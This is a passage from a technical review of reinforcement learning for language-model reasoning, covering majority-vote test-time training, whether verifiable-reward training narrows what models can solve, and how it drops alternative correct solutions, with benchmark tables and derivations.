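To see the effect on answers to individual problems, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems, with a reward for low entropy. In 22 cases, the model's greedy answer stayed right or wrong as before, and the model became more certain of it. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

Training on one problem can still correct another. He and colleagues took six problems on which the highest-reward trace was usually wrong and trained the model on each one alone. In every case, the model began to solve two other problems. However, these were the same two problems that the model had learned to solve when trained on them directly, so they were unusually easy to correct.

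This kind of transfer may explain how TTRL can end up more accurate than the majority vote that supplied its labels. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on MATH500, the model solved some problems that its initial vote had missed. But it still solved only about 90% of the problems that the vote had solved, so a rise in average accuracy can hide the loss of earlier solutions.

The clearest loss appears in *Evolving Language Models without Labels* by Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), who applied TTRL to Qwen3-4B-Base on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 10.0% to 16.7%, while pass@16 fell from 32.4% to 16.7%. The two final scores can be equal only if the model solves five problems on every attempt and never solves the other 25. Before training, 16 attempts would have solved about ten problems on average. With Qwen3-8B-Base, pass@16 fell from 39.4%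 to 20.0%, which was also the final single-attempt score.

After this training, a further vote could not correct the remaining errors, because it would return the same answers.

### Learning from minority answers

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a majority reward treats every minority trace as equally wrong, whatever its quality. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how often this discards a correct answer. They drew 32 samples for each training problem from a version of Qwen3-4B-Base partway through training with their method. As fewer samples agreed on the most common answer, the chance that it was correct fell almost linearly. The chance that at least one of the 32 samples was correct stayed well above that, but dropped sharply when agreement was very low.

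When a model's samples agree moderately, an outvoted answer is often the correct one. When hardly any samples agree, there may be no correct answer among them.

RESTRAIN treats the two situations differently. It considers each answer in turn as the possible label and weights the updates by that answer's share of the votes, with extra weight on common answers. This gives some positive signal to minority answers, both correct and wrong. If fewer than three of 16 traces agree, RESTRAIN instead makes all 16 less likely. Throughout training, it also gives less weight to problems on which the original model gave inconsistent answers.

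Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 DAPO problems and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0% |
| TTRL | 42.2% |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0% |
| RESTRAIN without the low-agreement penalty | 42.1% |
| RESTRAIN with only the majority answer as label | 37.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with true answers | 51.4% |

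The penalty added nearly nine points to the average, but the gain depended on its settings. Doubling its size lowered the average to 39.1%, and applying it whenever fewer than five traces agreed lowered it to 43.0%. Yu and colleagues suggest that harsher penalties suppress correct but infrequent reasoning. Giving every answer equal weight also failed, averaging 37.6%, because most rare answers are wrong. These settings would be hard to choose without an answer key, since finding the best ones requires benchmarks with known answers.

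Even at its best setting, the penalty lowers the probability of a correct answer that appears once among 16 scattered answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) is more selective, rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong and using negative labels to rule out others.

### Adding a reward for novelty

Zhou and colleagues try to keep alternatives available while still trusting the vote. Their method, EVOL-RL, gives majority traces a reward between 0.5 and 1 and minority traces a reward between −1 and −0.5. Within each group, traces that differ more from the others get a higher reward. A separate model turns each trace into a list of numbers, and EVOL-RL measures how similar these lists are. The novelty score of trace i is

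u = 1 − (s + m)/2

where s is its average similarity to traces in its own group and m is its similarity to the closest trace in the whole batch. EVOL-RL then rescales the scores within each group to run from 0 to 1. An unusual minority trace gets a milder penalty than a typical one, but it always scores below every majority trace. EVOL-RL also rewards high entropy and allows larger increases in the probability of rare traces that earn high rewards.

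The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on the AIME 2024 questions without their answers. The training did not include any AIME 2025 questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 pass@1 | AIME 2024 pass@16 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0% | 32.4% | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| TTRL | 16.7% | 16.7% | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| EVOL-RL | 20.6% | 40.9% | 17.1% | 42.0% |

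If EVOL-RL had only made the model guess more widely, pass@16 might have risen, but pass@1 probably would not have. Zhou and colleagues also examined problems where the majority answer was wrong, this time after training on MATH500. Between steps 40 and 105, the share of these problems with at least one correct minority trace fell from 45.1% to 38.3% under TTRL and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL. The set of problems with a wrong majority can change during training, so these figures don't follow the same problems over time.

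The novelty reward explains only part of the gain. After training on MATH500, removing it lowered pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%. After training on AIME 2024, removing it lowered the score only from 40.9% to 35.6%, while removing the entropy reward lowered it to 31.4%.

EVOL-RL also seems to preserve different routes to the same answer. Zhou and colleagues had a larger Qwen model compare pairs of correct solutions to the AIME 2024 problems. It judged that the two solutions took different approaches in 11.1% of 25 pairs before training and 22.2% of 51 pairs afterwards. The samples are small, and the judge is itself a language model. Still, the result fits EVOL-RL's reward scheme, which gives an uncommon route to the majority answer a higher reward than the usual route. A correct minority answer gets no such bonus over the majority answer, so it becomes common only if it starts winning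 votes.

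## Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can solve?

RLVR rewards a trace only if it passes the verifier, so it doesn't reinforce popular wrong answers the way self-training can. Yet even correct rewards may leave a model less able to solve some problems. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argued this in 2025 by comparing pass@k before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds.

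### Where the curves cross

The mathematics tests covered Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, with 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem on six benchmarks. Tests on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures showed the same pattern. On Minerva, a set of 272 undergraduate-level quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

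The gap developed gradually. The table tracks Qwen2.5-7B during GRPO training on 2,000 olympiad problems from the Omni-MATH set. The tests used 821 other Omni-MATH problems and MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
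| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

In the first 150 steps, pass@1 more than doubled on both tests while pass@256 barely changed. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 on Omni-MATH rose by 3.2 points, but pass@256 fell by 4.4 points, or about 36 problems. On MATH500, the model was still slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts after 150 steps, so the number of attempts the base model needs to catch up depends on how long training lasts.

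The answer also depends on the problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. The trained model scored 51.9% to the base model's 43.3% at 64 attempts and 57.1% to 52.5% at 128, and the two were level at 256. The base model needs fewer attempts on easy problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered wrongly under greedy decoding but correctly after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples.

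### Whether lucky guesses explain the crossing

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Guessing could favour base models, because their answers vary more. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 16 responses to a problem contained an average of 9.4 different answers before training and 8.0 afterwards.

To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, the 2025 comparison examined the traces for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, excluding problems that were easy to guess, the figures were five of six and four of six. The two models' curves also crossed on programming problems, where a solution must pass a whole test suite and a guess almost never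 does. Guessing probably inflates some of the scores at large k, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

CoT-pass@k counts a correct answer only if a model judge also accepts the reasoning. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), checking the reasoning can change how base and trained models compare. This is a fair challenge to results based on answers alone, although the judges that Taşaltı and colleagues tested rarely noticed an altered number. Judges may still catch an outright guess, which that test didn't cover.

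### Answers gained and lost

A model could in principle produce any answer given enough samples. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore ask which correct answers a model is likely to produce in a realistic number of samples. They call this set the model's empirical support. It contains the correct answers whose probability is above a threshold ε, which depends on the number of samples. With 8,192 samples, an answer with a probability of 0.04% will appear at least once about 95% of the time.

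Wu and colleagues drew between 1,024 and 16,384 samples per problem from models before and after RLVR. They counted the correct answers that both models found (kept), only the trained model found (gained) and only the base model found (lost). The tests covered mathematics, science, programming, logic puzzles and factual questions, except in the last row, which covers only mathematics.

| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost |
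|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5 billion parameters | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more answers than it gained, but the losses were often small. ProRL v2 lost about 7% of its base model's answers, and the two 14-billion-parameter models lost about 1%. These models also differ in their starting points and training, so the table doesn't show that increasing a model's size reduces its losses.

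Two rounds of sampling from an unchanged model would also find slightly different answers, with gains and losses about equal on average. Chance could explain Phi-4-reasoning-plus's 16 gains and 23 losses, but not ProRL v2's 48 gains and 175 losses.

The range of problems a model can solve also depends on the training method. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset in two ways and tested it with 256 samples per problem. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce written solutions, the model could solve 49 OlympiadBench problems that it couldn't solve before, but it could no longer solve 25 others. After training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, it gained 25 problems and lost 61. Written solutions can contain steps that the model would rarely write itself, while RLVR reinforces only what the model has sampled. The 2025 comparison found a similar contrast.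 In that study, a model trained on a stronger model's traces stayed above its base model across the whole pass@k curve.

### Losing a solution without losing the problem

Empirical support counts all traces that reach the same correct answer as one. Like pass@k, it can't show whether a model has lost some of its ways of solving a problem, because that requires comparing the reasoning in the traces.

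Cheng and colleagues counted the strategies that Qwen3-14B-Base used before and after RLVR, with 16 responses to each of 240 questions both times. A language model described the strategy in each response and grouped together those that used the same key idea. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. For one programming question, it fell from three to one.

During training, a model can lose a much larger share of its solutions than of the problems it can solve. In Zhou and Li's Countdown study, a model at step 275 of training could still solve 64% of the problems it had solved at step 50, but it produced only 31% of its earlier solutions.

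A model can have either loss and still gain new abilities. If it loses the ability to solve 40 problems but learns to solve 30 others, its total score falls by 10. Testing for new abilities therefore means looking at problems the base model could not solve and strategies it lacked.

### The case for new abilities

Supporters of RLVR object that many of the experiments used short training runs on subjects the base models already knew well. In *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for longer and reported that it could then solve problems its base model couldn't. Their method penalises drift from a reference model but periodically replaces that reference with a newer version of the model being trained, so the penalty can stabilise training without permanently tying the model to its starting point.

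Wu and colleagues' count includes ProRL's models, and four researchers worked on both papers. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts at each, and a ProRL model solved 83.3%. On a few puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated tasks, the ProRL model solved more than the base model when both were allowed many attempts. So prolonged training may well extend the range of problems a model can solve on some tasks while shrinking it overall.

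Cheng and colleagues found a clear gain with a larger model on one of these puzzles, BoxNet. After they trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems for 200 steps, its pass@1 on BoxNet rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. On mathematics benchmarks, training more often raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1024. On CodeContests, adding programming problems to the mathematics training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024.

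Wu and colleagues suggest that such gains come from combining skills the base model already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues argued for the same process earlier in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). Suppose a puzzle needs five steps and the base model gets each one right 20% of the time. It completes all five in 0.03% of attempts, so its chance of solving the puzzle at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) is about 28%. If training raises the success rate of each step to 60%, the model solves the puzzle in 8% of attempts and will almost certainly solve it at least once in 1,024.

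Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. The base model could already produce each step, and Wu and colleagues describe the result as amplification. But with only 20 attempts, the base model would almost never solve the puzzle, while the trained model usually would.

Some gains come from learning the answer format. On BoxNet and a dice puzzle, the base model often showed partial competence but didn't use the format the verifier required. Training fixed this, which made the model more useful without necessarily improving its reasoning.

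The best evidence that reinforcement learning produces new strategies comes from Cheng and colleagues' comparison of reasoning before and after training. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, but 12.7% of its responses used one that was absent from the base model's 16 responses. In one programming problem, the base model compared every pair of positions in all 16 responses, while 11 of the trained model's 16 responses used binary search, a much faster method. The base model may still use binary search occasionally, since a strategy with a 5% chance of appearing in each response would be missing from all 16 responses 44% of the time. Even so, a strategy that was rare or unused before training became the usual one for this problem.

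Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model of training, that changing how often a model chooses its existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k. When k is large, the score depends mostly on problems that the model solves about once in k attempts, and a small change in how often it uses a rare strategy can decide whether it solves them. Pass@1024 can therefore rise without the model gaining a new strategy, or fall even though the model has learned something.

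### Borrowing a few of the trained model's choices

Pass@k can also understate what training has added. Zhang and colleagues had their base model write each solution, but at every step they compared its most probable next token with the trained model's. Where the two differed, at about 4% of positions, they used the trained model's token. Elsewhere, they sampled from the base model. The table shows results on the 120 AIME problems.

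| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The combination kept most of the gain in pass@1 and solved more problems than the trained model at 256 attempts (95% confidence interval for the lead 0.8 to 11.0 points). The combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance. Picking one of the two models at random for each complete response, in proportions that matched the combination's pass@1, solved only 61.5% of problems at 256 attempts. The trained model had therefore learned useful choices that its own pass@256 didn't reflect, probably because its responses had also become less varied.

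Some of those choices involve no new mathematics. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain in pass@1. Tokens borrowed from the trained model later in the response contributed more, and inserting "Wait" by fixed rules made the model worse. Power sampling didn't consistently beat greedy decoding on AIME, but it nearly doubled the share of responses without a final answer, so the limit of 8,192 tokens may partly explain the result. On these harder problems, the trained model's advantage seems to come largely from choosing the right continuation at particular points.

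### The overtraining argument

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that standard RLVR tends to lower pass@k at large k, whether or not the model also learns something new. Training usually samples a few attempts, called rollouts, per problem. Suppose one of eight rollouts is correct, which suggests a success rate of 1/8. The chance that 256 attempts all fail is then (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁵. Pass@256 on this problem is already almost 1, so further training can't improve it.

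For a problem with success rate p, the benefit of a small increase in p is

d/dp [1 − (1 − p)^k] = k(1 − p)^(k−1)

With k = 256, this is 256 when p is zero and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is 1/8. Standard training still updates the model on the second kind of problem. The updates make its most common correct traces even more common. They can also make rare solutions to other problems less likely, because all problems share the same parameters. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining.

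To test the idea, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. The share of problems with seven or eight correct rollouts rose from 16% to 64%, so most of the later training went to problems the model already solved reliably. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

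They also followed individual problems from three benchmarks not used in training. Before training, the model failed all 256 attempts on 265 of the 976 problems. It solved 70 of these at least once after two epochs, and 38 after 20 epochs. But by then it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems it had solved before training, so the total number it could solve fell from 711 to 597.

Many of the gains may be luck, however, and the losses are much better established. If the success rate on a problem doesn't change, the chance that five correct samples all fall in the second of two equal batches is about 3%. Only three of the 38 gained problems had five or more correct samples after training, compared with 32 of the 152 lost problems before training.

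A second experiment gives the argument more support. Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks, while training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256. When every rollout is wrong, the updates can only make those rollouts less likely, which shifts probability to other outputs. The rise could therefore come from a wider search as well as from better reasoning.

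Together, the experiments give reason to doubt that a falling pass@256 means a model has learned nothing, but they don't show that the newly solved problems required reasoning the base model lacked.

### Bayesian Boundary Gating

Chen and colleagues turned the argument into a training method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which gives more weight to problems where an update could still raise pass@k. Eight rollouts reveal a problem's success rate only roughly. A problem with a 5% success rate fails all eight 66% of the time, although 256 attempts would almost certainly solve it. BBG therefore begins by treating all success rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then revises those probabilities after seeing m correct rollouts out of n. The problem's weight is the average benefit under the revised probabilities:

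u(m) = E[k(1 − p)^(k−1)]

With n = 8 and k = 16, a problem's weight is 6.0 with no correct rollouts, 2.1 with one, 0.66 with two and 0.19 with three. BBG skips problems with four or more, whose weights are below 0.05. If k were 256, about 97% of the total weight would go to problems with no correct rollouts. Chen and colleagues chose k = 16 as a compromise for tests with between 1 and 256 attempts. They also multiplied the weight of correct traces in the updates by 0.3, a technique from earlier work.

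The table compares BBG with REINFORCE, which uses every problem.

| Benchmark | Base pass@1 | BBG pass@1 | Base pass@256 | REINFORCE pass@256 | BBG pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

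BBG kept most of the improvement in pass@1, scoring one to three points below the best of the other methods, and avoided the losses at 256 attempts. But on three benchmarks its pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's, and its ten-point gain on AIME amounts to three problems. So BBG mainly preserved what the model could already solve, and there is only weak evidence that it enabled the model to solve more.

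Gating accounted for only part of this. On OlympiadBench, reducing the weight of correct traces without gating gave a pass@256 of 74.6%, compared with 68.7% for REINFORCE and 78.5% for BBG. Stopping early also helped. With the reduced weights alone, pass@256 on Minerva was 79.4% after five epochs and 77.9% after 20. Chen and colleagues tested one 7-billion-parameter model on one training set, with a single run per method, and they counted a response as correct if any of its marked answers matched. The experiments therefore need repeating, especially to confirm the small differences.

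### Larger models and time limits

Most of the models in these studies have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest have 32 billion. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026) reported another crossing with Qwen3-14B. RLVR raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so a single problem might account for the drop.

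Yang (2026) made a broader comparison in *What Outcome RL Buys*, testing 20 publicly released RLVR models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on physics and mathematics, with eight attempts per problem. All of them started from models that already wrote long reasoning. A long trace can hit the token limit before it reaches an answer, so a trained model may score higher simply because it finishes in time. At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing in time accounted for 82% of the change in single-attempt accuracy. Where the base models had enough tokens, most of the gain came from answering more reliably.

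Yang also measured how much the trained models gained on problems that their base models had finished eight times and always got wrong, then subtracted the gains in the reverse direction. The net gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. One of the models tested, ProRL v2, improved on physics at its training limit because it finished more often.

In eight attempts, a base model can easily miss a problem that it solves only rarely, so this measure should overcount new abilities if anything. Yang resampled or read the solutions to 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and the advantage held up for five of them (3.5%). However, the main physics set contained only problems that another model of the same general kind could sometimes solve, which left less room for new abilities to appear. Yang's separate test on 671 unfiltered physics problems also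 found little gain of this kind. RLVR mostly made these released models finish more often and answer more reliably, and it rarely gave them a correct answer that their base models had missed in all eight attempts.

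## How training drops alternative correct solutions

A verifier gives every correct solution the same reward. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) points out that a model that always writes one correct solution therefore gets the same reward as a model that spreads its probability evenly across twenty. RLVR still concentrates probability on a few solutions, because it changes the probabilities of common solutions more than those of rare ones and learns from small samples that usually contain no rare solutions.

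### Why the more common solution gains

Suppose a model chooses among whole solutions. Each solution i has a score zᵢ, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

A correct solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average reward J is the model's success rate. Training raises J by moving each score in proportion to its effect on J:

dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − J)

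Here rᵢ is the reward of solution i. The term in brackets is the same for every correct solution, but the factor pᵢ is not. A correct solution that the model writes three times as often gets three times the push. The log of pᵢ/pⱼ equals zᵢ − zⱼ, so for two correct solutions

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = (pᵢ − pⱼ)(1 − J)

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive the general version of this rule in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. The right-hand side is positive whenever solution i is the more likely one, so its lead keeps growing even though both solutions earn the same reward. This differs from the tree model of Bu and colleagues, where training favors easy steps because they lead to rewards more often.

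The table follows a model that starts with two correct solutions, at 30% and 10%, and one wrong one at 60%.

| Success rate | Common solution | Rarer solution | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 10% | 3.0 |
| 60% | 48% | 12% | 3.9 |
| 72% | 60% | 12% | 4.8 |
| 92% | 82% | 9% | 8.8 |
| 99% | 94% | 5% | 20 |

At first the rarer solution becomes slightly more likely, because the wrong one is losing probability quickly. The rarer solution then loses more than half of its share while the success rate rises from 72% to 99%. This fits the argument in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that diversity loss comes from further updates on problems the model already solves.

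The factor 1 − J also slows the drift as mistakes disappear. In the example, getting from 92% to 99% takes about three times as much training as reaching 92%. With two correct solutions, the ratio grows exponentially only while errors remain common, although Sinha and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. GRPO weakens this slowdown because it divides each update by the spread of rewards in the group of attempts. When seven of eight attempts are correct, the division makes the update about three times as large.

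### How small samples remove rare solutions

The formula describes the average update, but training samples only a few attempts per problem. A solution with a probability of 1% appears in a group of eight attempts with probability 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. In the other 92% of groups, any correct solutions that appear gain probability, and the missing solution usually loses it. If its probability stayed at 1%, the solution would have an 80% chance of appearing at least once in 20 passes through the training data. At 0.1%, the chance would be only 15%.

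When a rare solution does turn up, it makes up an eighth of the group and gets a much larger boost than its 1% share would suggest. Over many runs, these boosts balance the losses and give the average in the formula. In a single run, the result depends on chance, much as a rare gene variant can die out in a small population even if it is harmless.

Chance can make training favor one of several equally likely solutions, even though the formula predicts no drift in that case. Lochab and colleagues trained a toy model with three correct outputs. When all outputs started out equally likely, GRPO still concentrated on whichever correct one happened to get ahead. In a similar test, Sinha and colleagues trained a model to find high-reward regions in a grid that had four equally good ones. GRPO put most of the probability on a single region, despite a bonus for varied choices.

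Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible once a solution's probability is far below one divided by the group size, because training then almost never samples it.

### What a KL penalty changes

Some versions of RLVR subtract a penalty β × KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained model from the base model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the standard formula for the best possible model under such a penalty:

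p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here p₀ is the base model and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Two correct solutions have the same reward, so the exponential cancels in the ratio of their probabilities, and that ratio stays the same as in the base model. As β approaches zero, the best model becomes the base model with its wrong outputs removed and the correct ones scaled up (Dymetman, 2026, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*). In the example above, the two correct solutions would end at 75% and 25%.

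The penalty therefore helps preserve the base model's proportions, including the low probabilities of solutions it rarely wrote, but its effect is weak. Dropping a solution that makes up 1% of the correct probability raises the KL by only about 0.01. With β = 0.01, the penalty grows by 0.0001, which an accuracy gain of a hundredth of a percentage point would offset. Chance losses in sampling could easily outweigh such a small effect. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, likewise argue that this kind of penalty does little to stop a model from abandoning solutions, but their runs used no penalty and so don't test the claim.

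### Where Countdown solutions disappear

Zhou and Li used the Countdown puzzle to find out which part of a solution a model loses. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and no KL penalty, saved copies of the model during training, and drew 320 samples from these copies for each of 150 new puzzles.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
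| 25 | 0.5% | 41.6% | 18.9% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Coverage fell by two thirds between steps 50 and 275, but that drop was from a peak during training. The final model still beat the base model on every measure in the table, including 38.5% against 22.8% at 256 attempts. The base model put fewer than 3% of its outputs in the required format, so much of the early rise probably came from learning the format. Zhou and Li also write that pass@1 rose more than fiftyfold between steps 50 and 275, but their figures show less than a sixfold rise. A fiftyfold rise would fit a comparison with step 25.

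The narrowing also affected puzzles the model could still solve. On the 58 puzzles it solved at both step 50 and step 275, coverage fell from 56.4% to 28.6%.

Zhou and Li sorted the solutions into families by their first number and operator. For the puzzle that makes 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, one family starts with "4 ×" and another with "7 ×". The chance of solving a puzzle through a given family is then a product:

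P(solve through family b) = P(start with b) × P(finish correctly after starting with b)

They call the first factor access and the second execution. To measure execution, they gave the model an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *" and let it continue. At step 275, supplying the opening raised the share of attempts that reached a valid solution in that family from 1.8% to 21.2%.

Part of this increase is automatic, since the model no longer has to choose the opening. The comparison with step 50 is more informative, because that earlier model was also given openings and finished only 11.3% of attempts. Guessing doesn't explain the result either, since only 7.0% of the possible continuations of the arithmetic reach the target. On puzzles with four numbers, the completion rate was only 4.9%, compared with 1.3% for guessing.

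Token probabilities also fell most in the opening of a solution. Zhou and Li measured them for 1,530 valid solutions at training steps 25 and 275. Between those steps, the average token up to the first operator became about 90 times less likely, while the average token after it became about a quarter less likely. The later tokens still accounted for about a quarter of the total fall in log-probability because there are more of them.

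Late in training, the model could still finish many solutions that it had once used regularly, but it was much worse at finishing ones that had always been rare. Twenty-eight solution families each had at least a 5% share at step 50 but never appeared in 320 samples at step 275. Given the opening, the late model completed them 52.9% of the time, about as often as the earlier model did. Across a broader set of 276 families that the late model never started, its completion rate averaged only 8.7%.

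Training also made 33 puzzles unsolvable in practice, with the late model failing all 2,048 attempts at each. Formatting may explain some of these failures, because the model gave no answer in a valid format on any of these puzzles in the main test of 320 attempts. When Zhou and Li added a workable opening to failed attempts on 32 of these puzzles, the model completed a solution in the chosen family 17.6% of the time.

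A second set of saved models, which another developer trained with GRPO, showed the same narrowing. Between steps 25 and 450, pass@1 rose from 12.1% to 42.9%, while coverage fell from 46.7% to 26.8%. Supplying an opening raised completion in the chosen family from 10.4% to 18.8%. But it lowered the chance of finding any valid solution from 43.4% to 35.4%, so the model's usual openings were often more likely to lead to a valid solution.

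### Getting the lost solutions back

Zhou and Li then tried to restore variety to the PPO model at step 275. The table shows results on 100 puzzles with 64 samples each.

| Change | pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Ask for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Force a different first operator | 28.6% | 10.4% |
| Raise the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
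| Mix in the step-50 model's token predictions during reasoning | 27.7% | 12.4% |
| Average layers 20–28 with the step-50 model | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Draw half the samples from the step-50 model | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Prompting and moderate changes in temperature recovered little coverage. In a wider search over sampling settings, the best coverage was 19.4%, far below the 33.7% that the step-50 model reached with the same number of samples. Averaging part of the network's weights with those of the earlier model recovered some coverage without lowering accuracy. Using the earlier model for half the samples recovered the most coverage but made a single attempt much less likely to succeed.

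Zhou and Li also recovered solutions without using an earlier model, by dividing attempts among openings that the solver knew would work. At step 275, this raised coverage by 7.7 percentage points over ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens. The method made no difference at step 50, when the model still varied its openings without help. It is of little use on problems where nobody knows which openings can succeed.

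Zhou and Li also tested whether learning to solve the puzzles had to narrow the model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the starting point of the GRPO models, on worked solutions from the solver. With up to four solutions per training puzzle, it reached a pass@1 of 33.3% and a coverage of 70.9%. The GRPO model had a higher pass@1, at 42.9%, but a coverage of only 26.8%. Training on one solution per puzzle gave a coverage of 47.1%, but a pass@1 of just 12.0%. So learning correct solutions doesn't in itself require such narrowing. But when Zhou and Li continued training the varied model with GRPO, its outputs became highly predictable again.

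Countdown solutions are short, and the PPO run used only one attempt per puzzle in each update, which makes it especially easy to miss rare solutions. On ordinary mathematics problems, Zhou and Li could only compare the first calculation in each trace. RLVR reduced the entropy of first calculations, a measure of their variety, by 30% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 41% in the 14-billion-parameter one, while the average pass@64 hardly changed.

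One GSM8K problem shows such a loss. A baker meant to make twice as many cookies as last year, made 15 too many, dropped 5 and has 110 left. In 10 of its 59 correct traces, the 7-billion-parameter base model worked backwards to find last year's number, adding 5, subtracting 15 and halving the result. After RLVR, the model still solved the problem, but none of its 64 traces worked backwards, and 53 set up the same equation.

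Zhou and Li gave the trained model first calculations that the base model had used but the trained model had not used in any of 64 samples. It then finished correctly 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH500, even though longer solutions leave more room for later errors.

### Which training stage removes variety

Developers usually fine-tune a model on written examples before they apply RLVR, and this fine-tuning can remove more variety than reinforcement learning does. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a copy from every stage. These models go through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning.

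Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. Think models write out their reasoning before answering, while Instruct models answer directly.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
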